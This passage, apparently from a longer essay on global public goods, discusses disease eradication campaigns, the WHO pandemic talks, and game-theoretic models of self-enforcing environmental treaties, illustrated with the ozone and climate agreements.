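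A global sovereign could have forced rich countries to contribute. Global Policy's essay argues that strong public opinion could have much the same effect. Smallpox fits that argument poorly, because there was hardly any public pressure. The campaign managed without it because two rival superpowers backed the effort and it cost very little.

### Polio and the limits of state control

Polio is harder to find than smallpox. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so by the time doctors notice a paralysed child, the virus has usually passed through many people who felt well. Vaccinators therefore have to keep coverage high over wide areas, not just around known cases, and give each child several doses. The oral vaccine also contains a weakened live virus, which can spread where coverage is below about 80% and gradually regain the ability to paralyse.

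The Global Polio Eradication Initiative, a partnership that includes WHO and the Gates Foundation, began in 1988, when polio paralysed about 350,000 children. The organisers planned a 12-year effort, according to *Challenges to global measles eradication*. By 2013 the initiative had cost more than $9 billion, roughly thirty times as much as the smallpox campaign before adjusting for inflation.

Wild polio is now endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan, which had 52 cases between them in 2025. Pakistan's cases fell from 74 in 2024 to 31 in 2025 and nine by mid-November 2026, according to Arab News' *Japan announces $4.3 million grant for Pakistan’s anti-polio campaign* (2026). *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed* (Memish and Ahmed, 2026) reports that Afghanistan's cases rose from 21 in 2025 to 42 by late October 2026. Vaccinators there have not gone from house to house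 since late 2024, and some families cannot travel to a mosque or clinic for vaccination. In October 2025, scientists found wild polio in Hamburg's sewage that matched virus from Afghanistan, according to NDTV's *Why People Still Get Polio In Some Countries And Not In Others*.

Pakistan does not fit Proposition 5 well, because its government is trying hard to eradicate polio. It deploys more than 400,000 front-line workers, but militants attack them, and in September 2026 gunmen killed two police constables guarding a team. The weakest link is partly territory that the state struggles to control, and a world sovereign would face the same difficulty. Polio transmission continued throughout the twenty years that American-led forces spent in Afghanistan, although stopping it was never their main purpose.

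Money is a more familiar obstacle. The National's *Polio funding cuts and war threaten 40-year effort to wipe out disease* (2025) reported that the polio eradication initiative faced a 30% cut in 2026 and a $1.7 billion shortfall up to 2029. In *World Polio Day*, Levin (2026) says that Britain has since decided to end its direct funding, and Ake (2026) reports that extra vaccination rounds against an outbreak of type 2 poliovirus in the Democratic Republic of Congo still had no funding in October 2026. Other donors have given more, but Japan's increase in its annual grant for vaccine in Pakistan, from $3.5 million to $4.3 million, is tiny beside the shortfall.

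The United States, the largest donor to smallpox eradication, says its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), and nobody could stop it from leaving. It has not entirely abandoned the effort to end polio. Gulf News' *WHO sees ‘historic opportunity’ to end polio in Pakistan* (2026) reports that an official from its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention joined a delegation that visited Pakistan in July.

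### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of their output, at least half of it as a donation. The agreement gives WHO no power to impose lockdowns or vaccination.

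Negotiators missed their first deadline, May 2026. The main dispute, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, is over anonymous access to genetic sequences. Rich countries want users to have it, but poorer countries object that nobody could then tell which companies owed them anything. Cullinan's *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (2026) reports that in September the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that polarisation over access could derail the agreement. After that month's talks, members still had not agreed on which laboratories and databases would take part, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). The ninth round ended on 13 November without a final text, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser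 l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that negotiators will meet three more times before the World Health Assembly of May 2027.

This bargain is harder to enforce than the one over smallpox because the two sides act at different times. A poor country would hand over its samples at the start of an outbreak and have little left to bargain with when vaccines became available months later. A rich country would have to send doses abroad while its own people were still asking for them. Contracts with manufacturers could help because courts can enforce them, but a frightened government might still block exports.

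Smallpox eradication did not meet the first condition for requiring a world sovereign, because endemic countries wanted to be rid of the disease and donors gained by helping them. Polio may meet the first two conditions if donors give up, but a sovereign would do better only if it could get vaccinators safely into places where today's governments cannot. The Pandemic Agreement could meet the first condition if countries refuse to share samples or vaccines during an outbreak, and its members have not yet agreed on their obligations to one another.

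## How large a treaty can be when no one enforces it

A single country rarely gets as high a return from paying for an aggregate-effort good as the United States got from smallpox eradication. When a country cuts pollution that drifts across borders, most of the benefit goes abroad, so a treaty has to get many countries to do something that none of them would do alone. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that such a treaty can achieve little more than no treaty would if many countries share the resource and nobody can make them join.

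### Why three countries join

In Barrett's model, each country decides for itself whether to join. The members then choose the contributions that give them the highest combined payoff, while each outsider maximizes its own. A treaty is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces these conditions to a 1983 paper on price-fixing cartels. Cartels have the same problem, because a firm may do best outside a cartel that keeps prices high.

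Barrett and Dannenberg use simple payoffs. Each country that contributes gives 2 to every country, including itself. A country that does not contribute keeps 5. If k countries contribute, each of them gets 2k and every other country gets 5 + 2k. Without a treaty, no country contributes, because it would give up 5 to gain 2, so every country gets 5.

In a treaty with n members, each contribution costs 5 and is worth 2n to the members together. They contribute only if 2n is more than 5, so there must be at least three members.

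| Members | Do they contribute? | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | Yes | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| 4 | Yes | 8 | 13 | 11 |
| 5 | Yes | 10 | 15 | 13 |

A treaty with three members is stable. If one member left, the other two would stop contributing, and the one that left would get 5 instead of 6. An outsider has no reason to join, because it gets 11 by staying out and would get only 8 as the fourth member.

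A treaty of four fails because a member that leaves gets 11 instead of 8, as the other three keep contributing without it. A treaty of two fails because a third country would want to join. Its arrival would make contributing worthwhile for all three, and its own payoff would rise from 5 to 6. (With no members or only one, joining changes nothing, so the model also has to assume that an indifferent country joins.)

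This reasoning doesn't depend on the number of outsiders, so the stable treaty has three members whether the world has three countries or 200. With ten countries, the three members get a total of 18 and the seven outsiders get a total of 77, which makes 95 for all ten.

| Total payoff | 10 countries | 100 countries |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 50 | 500 |
| Stable treaty of three | 95 | 1,085 |
| Full cooperation | 200 | 20,000 |
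| Share of the possible gain that the stable treaty captures | 30% | 3% |

Most of the gain goes to countries that do nothing for it. Each member ends up 1 better off than with no treaty, and each outsider ends up 6 better off. Every country would therefore like the treaty to exist but would rather stay out of it, and the model does not determine which three join. In a paper for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Barrett suggests that the question of who joins is less of a puzzle when countries differ, because some gain more from joining than others.

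### When each extra unit costs more

Countries usually choose how much to contribute, and each further unit tends to cost more than the last. In the FAO paper, a country's net benefit is

wQ − cq²/2,

where q is its own pollution cut, Q is the total cut by all countries, and w and c are constants. A country acting alone cuts w/c, and each member of a treaty with n members cuts nw/c, so everyone who stays cuts less after a departure.

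The paper works through a case with ten countries, w = 10 and c = 0.25. Each member of a three-country treaty cuts 120 units, and if one left, the other two would cut 80 each. A member would get 4,600 whether it stayed or left, and Barrett assumes that it stays. In a four-country treaty, a member would get 5,600 by staying and 6,200 by leaving, so the treaty again stops at three members. The three-country treaty captures about 12% of the possible gain. With 100 countries the share would be only 0.1%, according to a formula in Karp and Simon's *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (2012).

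Some versions of the model do produce large treaties. In the linear example, the stable number of members is the cost of contributing divided by the benefit to each country, rounded up, so 5/2 gives 3. If a contribution brought each country only 0.026 instead of 2, the stable treaty would have 193 members, because 5/0.026 is about 192.3. But each member would get 5.018, compared with 5 without a treaty, and even full cooperation among 200 countries would give each of them only 5.2. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998) finds the same pattern more generally. Depending on the problem, full cooperation can fail with only three countries or hold with 200, but cooperation on that scale holds only when there is little to gain from it.

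### Threats that countries would rather not carry out

Countries deal with each other year after year, so they can punish cheating later. Under a "grim" threat, every country cooperates until one cheats, and then none of them ever cooperates again. The threat works only if countries care enough about the future. Economists measure this with the discount factor δ, the value today of receiving 1 next year. Suppose a country gets C a year from cooperation, D in a year when it cheats and the others do not, and P a year once cooperation has ended. Cheating does not pay if

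δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

In the FAO paper's ten-country case, C is 20,000, D is 36,200 and P is 3,800, so the threshold, (D − C)/(D − P), is 16,200/32,400, or 1/2. The next part of the paper shows that with these costs the threshold is 1/2 for any number of countries. Few governments value next year's payoffs at less than half of this year's, so the grim threat seems to make full cooperation possible worldwide.

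Once a country has cheated, the punishers would get 3,800 a year if they carried out the threat and 20,000 if they forgave the cheater and resumed cooperation. They would rather renegotiate, and a country that expects this has no reason to fear the threat. A threat is renegotiation-proof only if the punishers do at least as well by carrying it out as by resuming cooperation.

Barrett applied this test to a problem in which every unit of pollution cut costs the same amount d. Further cuts bring smaller and smaller benefits, until the total reaches a and they bring none. The constant b sets how steeply the benefits fall. If countries barely discount the future, the largest number that can sustain full cooperation is

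N = min(ab/d − 1, 2ab/(3d) − 1/3), rounded down.

With a = 100, b = 1 and d = 0.99, the ceiling is 67 countries. If the cost falls to 0.65, the ceiling rises to 102. Repetition therefore allows much larger treaties than the three-country result does. In a world of 100 countries with a cost of 0.99, countries acting separately would cut 1 unit out of the 100 worth cutting. A treaty could raise that to 99, but it would not hold. At a cost of 0.65, full cooperation would hold, but countries would already cut 35 units without a treaty. The treaty holds in the case where it adds less, although it would still nearly triple the total cut.

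The FAO paper gives a bleaker example, in which rich countries pay poorer ones to conserve species. The constant c now sets how steeply conservation costs rise. The paper fixes a at 10 and varies b and c. The rows below show its results for b = 100.

| c | Most rich countries that can sustain full cooperation | Gain from full cooperation among 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1,823 |
| 1 | 7 | 124 |
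| 0.1 | 23 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 71 | 0.02 |

Twenty countries could sustain full cooperation only when it would bring them almost nothing. Barrett concludes more generally that treaties with many members are unlikely to demand much more than countries would have done anyway. When many countries share a problem, one country's defection does the others little harm, so they would not accept much harm to themselves to punish it. But each country gets only a small share of the benefit from its own effort, so a small punishment would not keep it in the treaty.

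As with the Helsinki Protocol, the number of countries that signed the UN's biodiversity convention is weak evidence that it changed what they did. About 150 signed in 1992, as one would expect whether the convention achieved nearly full cooperation or merely recorded what they already intended to do. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* instead compares the penalties in two agreements on controlling desert locusts, one with four signatories in north-west Africa and one with 14 in the Near East. Both contain the same penalty clause, and the paper suggests that a harsher punishment might not have been credible for the larger group. The paper more or less concedes that two treaties are too few to test a theory.

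Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, propose a way round the ceiling. After a country falls short, their rule shifts part of the burden onto it without changing the total:

next liability = target + factor × (own shortfall − average shortfall).

Suppose three countries each have a target of 10 and one delivers only 7. Its shortfall is 3, and the average shortfall is 1. If the rule multiplies each country's difference from the average by 3 and adds the result to its next target, the country that fell short owes 16 the next year and the others owe 7 each, so the total is still 30. The other two gain because they owe less, so they have no reason to forgive the shortfall. Heitzig and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no country or group of countries would gain by departing from the rule, however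 many countries there are.

The assumptions are demanding. Everyone must be able to see what each country contributed, and countries must be able to trade contributions so that an extra unit costs all of them the same. If the cheater refuses to deliver its 16, the rule raises its liability again and lowers everyone else's, eventually below zero. The others would then have to pollute more than they would have without any agreement, and it is hard to imagine governments doing this on purpose.

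Economists also disagree about whether joining or complying is the harder problem. Barrett argued in 1998 that the real constraint is deterring countries from staying out. Harstad, in *On International Cooperation* (2024), considers compliance arguably harder, because members do less from the start if a country stays out, whereas a country that joins and cheats benefits from their full effort until they notice. In his model, if others notice cheating with probability p, the grim threat works only when the discount factor is at least 1/(1 + p). The minimum is 1/2 when detection is certain, 2/3 when p is 1/2, and 0.91 when p is 1/10. Harstad's argument is therefore stronger for activities that states can hide.

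### What happens after a country leaves

Barrett's model produces a small stable treaty because it assumes that when one member leaves, the others stay and adjust their contributions. Grabisch and colleagues contrast this with Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens, who assume that any departure ends the treaty. In the linear example with ten countries, a leaver's payoff would then fall from 20 to 5, so nobody would leave. But the other nine would get 18 each if they kept the treaty going, and it is not obvious why they would end it and get 5 instead.

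A farsighted country works out which others would leave after it, so it makes neither assumption. Harstad explains this reasoning for a case where countries can leave a treaty but not join one. In the linear example, a treaty of three is stable, as before. A member that left a treaty of six would expect two more to follow, because treaties of five and four are unstable. It would then be outside a treaty of three with a payoff of 11, compared with 12 if it had stayed. A treaty of six is therefore stable, as are treaties of nine, twelve and so on. With rising costs, Harstad gives the stable sizes as 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20.

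With 100 countries, a treaty of 99 would capture 99% of the possible gain, compared with 3% for a treaty of three. But the treaty of three is also stable, as is a treaty of any multiple of three in between, so we can't predict which one countries will reach just by assuming they are farsighted. Farsightedness can keep a large treaty together once it exists, but it doesn't explain how 99 countries came to join when each would rather have been the one left out.

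Grabisch and colleagues find that a charge for leaving can make larger treaties stable. In the linear example, a member of any treaty with four or more members gains 3 by leaving, so a charge above 3 would keep all of them in. But the charge has a similar limitation. It gives a fourth country no reason to join a treaty of three, because countries that never join never pay it. A penalty that also falls on outsiders, such as a trade restriction, gives them a reason to join.

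### Cheaper technology and modest promises

Karp and Simon challenge the mathematics by showing that it depends on an assumption about costs. When benefits are linear, a stable treaty never has more than three members if marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) rises at a steady or increasing rate. They see no good reason to expect real costs to rise this way, particularly when countries can choose between technologies. Without this assumption, a stable treaty can have any number of members, even when there is a great deal to gain.

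In their example, countries burn coal and can switch to gas or solar power. Suppose there are ten of them. When one country switches to solar, every country gains 100 and the switching country pays 275. When one switches to gas, every country gains 80 and the switching country pays 90. No country would switch alone. If all ten join a treaty, they choose solar and each gets 1,000 − 275 = 725. If one leaves, the other nine choose gas, because solar would cost each of them 185 more than gas and each switch would add only 180 to the nine's combined benefit. The country that left then gets 9 × 80 = 720, slightly less than the 725 it would get by staying, so the treaty of ten holds and captures the entire gain.

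This treaty holds by a very small margin. If solar cost 285, members would get 715 and would prefer to leave. If it cost 265, the treaty would also fail, because the other nine would keep using solar and the leaver would get 900. Karp and Simon acknowledge that large treaties may be sensitive to such numbers. A treaty in which two countries switch to gas is also stable in this example, and a third country would lose by joining it, so a treaty that starts small could stay small. Their work shows that the three-country result does not always hold, but it gives little reason to expect large treaties to be common. They also cite three laboratory studies that moderately support the prediction of low participation in the simplest game.

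Treaties may attract more members by asking less of them. In Harstad's version, each member gives the others' interests a weight w relative to its own, and a treaty can have at most 1 + 2/w members. A weight of 1 gives the usual limit of three members, while a weight of 0.2 allows eleven. Each member of the eleven-country treaty contributes exactly as much as a member of the three-country treaty. In a world of eleven countries, the larger treaty captures 36% of the possible gain and the smaller one about 10%. In *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2022) similarly find that looser agreements attract more members and leave countries better off, although they end sooner. They point out that the pessimistic predictions about membership come from the optimistic assumption that members will put their joint welfare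 ahead of their own.

Harstad's other route to larger treaties depends on how long the treaties last. A country that has invested in clean energy can cut emissions cheaply, so in the next negotiation the others will press it for deeper cuts. Countries therefore invest too little when they expect to negotiate again soon. A full group of members avoids this by signing a long treaty. If one country stays out, the rest may prefer a short treaty in the hope that it will join next time, and they invest less as a result. The absent country suffers too, because the members then pollute more. This makes staying out less attractive, so more countries join.

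How many countries join depends on the costs. With a discount factor of 0.9, Harstad's formulas allow up to 21 members if the cost of green investment rises as steeply as the cost of using less energy, but only four if it rises twice as steeply. He also cites a 2023 paper by Eichner and Kollenbach in which a different order of decisions removes the underinvestment, and the treaty shrinks again. In all these versions, Harstad assumes that members can bind themselves to the emission limits they negotiate. His model explains why many countries might sign an ambitious treaty, but to keep them to it, he relies on the same threats of ending cooperation that Barrett expected countries to renegotiate.

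## The ozone and climate treaties: the same kind of good, different results

Barrett's model predicts that when countries have a lot to gain from cooperating, a treaty will keep only a few members. Yet every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Protecting the ozone layer and limiting climate change are both aggregate-effort goods, because the gases mix throughout the atmosphere, so a tonne does the same damage wherever it is released. Countries have stopped making nearly all the chemicals that the ozone treaty first targeted, but greenhouse gas emissions remain near their record level.

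### How the Montreal Protocol works

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in aerosol sprays, refrigerators, air conditioners and foams. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which breaks down the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1987 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later agreed to phase them out completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

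In 1990 the parties set up a fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China and India, which had stayed out, joined in 1991 and 1992. The protocol also had a minimum participation rule, under which it took effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Parties may not trade controlled substances with a country outside the treaty unless that country shows that it is keeping to the limits.

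The trade ban gives countries a reason to join once enough others have. Suppose there are 101 countries, trade with each partner is worth 1, and giving up CFCs costs a country 20 more than its own share of the benefit. For simplicity, suppose also that members and outsiders cannot trade with each other at all. If k of the other 100 countries have joined, a country that joins trades with those k and pays 20, while a country that stays out trades with the other 100 − k. Joining pays if

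k − 20 > 100 − k,

which means k must be more than 60.

| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 80 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 61 | 41 | 39 |
| 100 | 80 | 0 |

The table leaves out the benefit from other countries' cuts, which every country gets whether or not it joins. The tipping point is 60 members. A treaty with 20 members would lose them, but above the tipping point each new member makes joining more attractive to the next country. If the treaty takes effect only when 62 countries have ratified it, no country risks losing most of its trade by ratifying early. If a fund pays each country 10 towards its costs, the tipping point falls to 55.

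The ban is also more credible than a threat to stop cutting pollution. Parties that refuse to buy CFCs from outsiders protect their own manufacturers, who might otherwise lose business to factories that moved abroad to escape the rules.

### Cheap substitutes or the trade ban

Another explanation for the treaty's success is that CFCs were cheap to replace and the United States would have gained by cutting them even if no other country did. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that unilateral cuts would bring the country benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. The United States therefore had the same kind of reason to act alone as a large country facing an asteroid. It still wanted other countries to join, because the estimated benefits rose to about $3.6 trillion if they cut too.

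This explains American support better than it explains universal membership, and it is compatible with the effect of the trade ban. In the example, if giving up CFCs had a net cost of 80 instead of 20, the tipping point would rise from 60 to 90. At a net cost of 100 or more, a country would never gain by joining, however many others had joined. The ban could bring in reluctant countries partly because the substitutes were cheap.

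Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used treaty ratification dates to estimate whether countries influenced one another's decisions to join. Countries might ratify at about the same time without such influence, for example because substitutes had become cheaper for all of them. Wagner therefore modelled governments as repeatedly deciding whether to join while the benefits of membership grew. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, his results show that early adoption of the Montreal Protocol caused other countries to adopt it, because of the trade restriction. Each country ratified the protocol only once, so this conclusion depends heavily on the model.

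### Illegal CFCs and the ozone layer's recovery

By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. But in 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. The next year, another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The source of the rest remains uncertain. Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal production sites, and by 2019 global emissions were roughly back to their level before the rise. Nobody had to restrict trade with China, but the treaty depended on China's government acting against its own companies.

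The protocol also has a large legal gap. Reimann et al. (2026) explain that it does not restrict ozone-depleting substances used as feedstock, the ingredients for other chemicals. They project that 3.6% of this feedstock will escape into the air between 2024 and 2100 if nothing changes, compared with an earlier estimate of 0.5%. These emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration (*Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*).

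The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) helps produce a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 assessment projected the ozone layer would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

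The ozone hole's size varies too much from year to year for a single year to show the trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at about 27 million square kilometres. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over the Antarctic. The hole could have been 3 to 5 million square kilometres larger if the air still held as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as it did in 2000.

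### Targets without enforcement

CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. A slide by Barrett, in *The Paris Agreement*, cites a 2007 study that found the Montreal Protocol had cut greenhouse gas emissions by four to five times as much as the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding climate targets, aimed to cut them.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set targets for rich countries that averaged about 5% below their 1990 emissions for the years 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no targets, and the United States signed but never ratified. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30% penalty. Heitzig and colleagues' rule also adds shortfalls to later targets, but under Kyoto a country could avoid the penalty by refusing a target for the next period. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, left the treaty in 2012. Japan and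 Russia stayed in but took no second target. The second set of targets covered 2013 to 2020 and became legally binding on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own pledge and imposes no penalty for missing it. Nearly every country joined. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. According to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*, US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, by far the largest increase of any country.

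The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) compares the pledges with the UN Environment Programme's path for keeping warming as close to 1.5°C as is still possible. On that path, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C before falling.

| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Current pledges, if countries keep them | 5–8% | 11–15% |
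| Path with the least warming above 1.5°C | 18% | 45% |

*Cuts are relative to 2025 emissions.*

Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces the UN summary, puts the emissions gap in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes a year. Even keeping warming below 2°C would require countries to cut 6 billion tonnes more than they have pledged.

The pledges also add little to what governments are already doing. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports projected warming by 2100 of 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries meet their pledges and continue with similar efforts. Barrett's theory would predict such a small difference from a treaty with almost universal membership. The gap between pledges and policies has narrowed, but mainly because the UN stopped counting the American pledge when the United States left.

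Paris may still have helped. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, and the UN report finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. But solar and wind power also spread faster than the most optimistic forecasts, so the slowdown can't all be due to the treaty.

### Climate clubs and retaliation

In 2015 Nordhaus proposed a climate club, whose members would adopt a common carbon tax and charge a tariff on imports from nonmembers. In his simulations, all, some or no countries join, depending on the levels of the tax and the tariff. If all join, nobody pays the tariff. The proposal depends on nonmembers agreeing beforehand not to retaliate with their own tariffs, and Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that nonmembers would keep that promise.

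Barrett and Dannenberg first analyse what happens if outsiders do keep it. Each country compares its gain from free riding with two possible gains from trade. A country alone in the club can gain by taxing imports from everyone else, because foreign sellers may lower their prices to keep its business. The last country to join gains by escaping everyone else's tariffs. The table shows four possible results when free riding is worth 3.

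| Gain to the only member from imposing tariffs | Gain to the last country from escaping them | Who joins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Nobody (prisoners' dilemma) |
| 4 | 2 | Some countries (a game called chicken) |
| 2 | 4 | Everybody or nobody (coordination) |
| 4 | 4 | Everybody |

If outsiders retaliate, only the prisoners' dilemma and the coordination problem remain. A lone member faces tariffs from every other country, so starting the club is costly. In the coordination problem, the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries, as it was in the CFC example. A country that thinks each of the others is equally likely to join or stay out is therefore safer staying out.

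The same arithmetic helps explain why a trade penalty might work for ozone and fail for climate. Replacing fossil fuels affects far more of an economy than replacing CFCs does, so countries gain more by free riding on a climate treaty. The penalty would have to put more valuable trade at risk to outweigh that gain, or countries would still face a prisoners' dilemma.

### What happened in the laboratory

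Barrett and Dannenberg tested linkage with 600 students at two German universities, who played for money in groups of five. Each student chose between a red card, which supplied the public good, and a black card, which did not. The instructions never mentioned trade or public goods. After five rounds without linkage, the groups voted four times on whether to link the public good to trade, and played five rounds after each vote.

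In the unilateral version, a single vote imposed linkage on the whole group, and everyone could still choose either card. In the multilateral version, linkage needed enough votes to reach the tipping point, which was three out of five when trade was worth a lot and four when it was worth less. Those who had voted for linkage had to supply the public good.

| | Groups linked after first vote | Groups linked after last vote | Contributions in linked groups after last vote |
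|---|---|---|---|
| High trade gains, unilateral | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| High trade gains, multilateral | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| Low trade gains, unilateral | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Low trade gains, multilateral | 40% | 75% | 100% |

Students linked sooner when one of them could do it alone, but groups with this option more often failed to coordinate. When the gains from trade were low, these groups earned an average of 10.8 tokens a round after the first vote, slightly less than the 11.3 they had earned before linking. When these groups failed to coordinate, they either kept failing or gave up on linkage in 15 of 18 cases.

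The commitment to contribute mattered more than the voting rule. In another version of the game, students needed the same majority to link but could still play either card afterwards, and they did no better than the unilateral groups. By analogy, governments might get little from declaring together that they favour a climate club unless they are also bound to cut emissions. But the students all had the same payoffs, while countries differ greatly in how much they trade and emit.

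### Europe's carbon border charge

The European Union's carbon border adjustment mechanism now puts a carbon charge on imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. The charge took effect in January 2026, although importers are due to start buying certificates for that year's goods only in February 2027.

The charge starts low because the EU still gives its own producers free emission permits, which it will phase out by 2034. In 2026 importers get an allowance equal to 97.5% of a benchmark for each product. Suppose making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the benchmark is 1.4 tonnes and permits cost €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The importer pays for 2 − 0.975 × 1.4 = 0.635 tonnes, or about €51. Once the free permits are gone, it would pay €160. The importer can deduct any carbon price paid in the country of origin.

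This deduction gives foreign governments a reason to tax carbon themselves and keep the money. In 2025 China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium, and Turkey passed a law to create one. Both steps fit the theory, but the two governments were already planning carbon markets, so it is hard to tell how much the charge contributed.

The European charge is much weaker than Nordhaus's tariff. It applies to a few products and depends on how much carbon was emitted in making them, not on whether the exporting country belongs to a club. An American company that makes clean steel would pay little even though the United States has left the Paris Agreement. The EU also acted unilaterally, the riskier approach in the laboratory, and other countries have objected. Russia challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization in 2025, and the United States got the EU to promise flexibility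 in applying it.

Countries can also use trade penalties to block climate action. In October 2025 the United States threatened tariffs and port fees against countries that supported a carbon price on shipping, and members of the International Maritime Organization voted to postpone the decision for a year. Barrett had recommended separate treaties for certain industries, including shipping. An earlier agreement on oil pollution from ships had succeeded because coastal states could keep substandard tankers out of their ports.

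Barrett also cites the Kigali Amendment, which extends the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs. WMO reports that 164 parties have ratified the amendment and that it should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The amendment bans trade in HFCs with non-parties from 2033.

Ozone depletion does not meet the first condition for requiring a world sovereign, because the Montreal Protocol gives countries enough reason to join and comply. Climate change may meet the first condition, and it meets the second if trade penalties cannot change the behavior of large emitters that can retaliate. It is unclear whether climate change meets the third, because a sovereign could impose a carbon price everywhere but might not be able to keep it in place. Even national governments have dropped carbon taxes under political pressure, as Australia did in 2014.

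## Whether fear of catastrophe can hold a treaty together

The climate treaties have no penalty strong enough to stop free riding, but the threat of a climate catastrophe might serve as one. Beyond a certain amount of warming, for example, a polar ice sheet could begin an unstoppable collapse. If every country knew exactly where that point lay, none would want to push the world past it. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) concluded that a treaty can work in that case, but will usually fail if countries are unsure where the danger begins.

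### When everyone knows the threshold

Barrett adds a catastrophe to his earlier model with rising costs, in which a country that cuts q units gets bQ − cq²/2 from a total cut of Q. Here b is the benefit of slowing gradual warming. If the total cut by all N countries falls short of a threshold T, a catastrophe also costs each country X. Suppose the others each cut T/N, so that the world just reaches the threshold if the last country does the same. That country has no reason to back out if

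X ≥ (c/2)(T/N − b/c)².

With 20 countries, b = c = 1 and a threshold of 600, each country has to cut 30 units. A country that ignored the catastrophe would cut only 1. By dropping from 30 to 1, it would save 449.5 in costs and lose 29 in benefits, a net gain of 420.5, but it would also bring on the catastrophe. If X is more than 420.5, it will therefore keep its promise, and the countries face a coordination problem, which a treaty can solve.

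The 20 countries together gain from avoiding the catastrophe whenever X is at least 50. Between 50 and 420.5, they face a cooperation problem that no treaty solves in this example. The two figures differ because a country's cuts also slow gradual warming, which mostly benefits other countries. If cuts only prevented the catastrophe, both figures would be 450.

### A game that half the groups lost

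In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues tested a similar situation with ten groups of six students. Each student started with €40 and, in each of ten rounds, paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, each student had a 90% chance of losing their remaining money.

If all six pay €20, each keeps €20. If nobody pays, each has a 10% chance of keeping €40, which is worth €4 on average. Yet half the groups missed the target. Barrett thinks this was mainly because the students could not talk to each other, let alone negotiate a treaty.

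Suppose they had agreed to pay €20 each and one had then withdrawn. The other five could pay €16.80 each, or €84 in total, leaving the quitter to decide whether to pay the missing €36. The quitter would keep €4 if it paid and could expect €4 on average if it didn't, and Barrett assumes that it pays. The five would then keep €23.20 each, while the quitter would keep €4 instead of the €20 it would have kept under the agreement, so nobody would want to withdraw.

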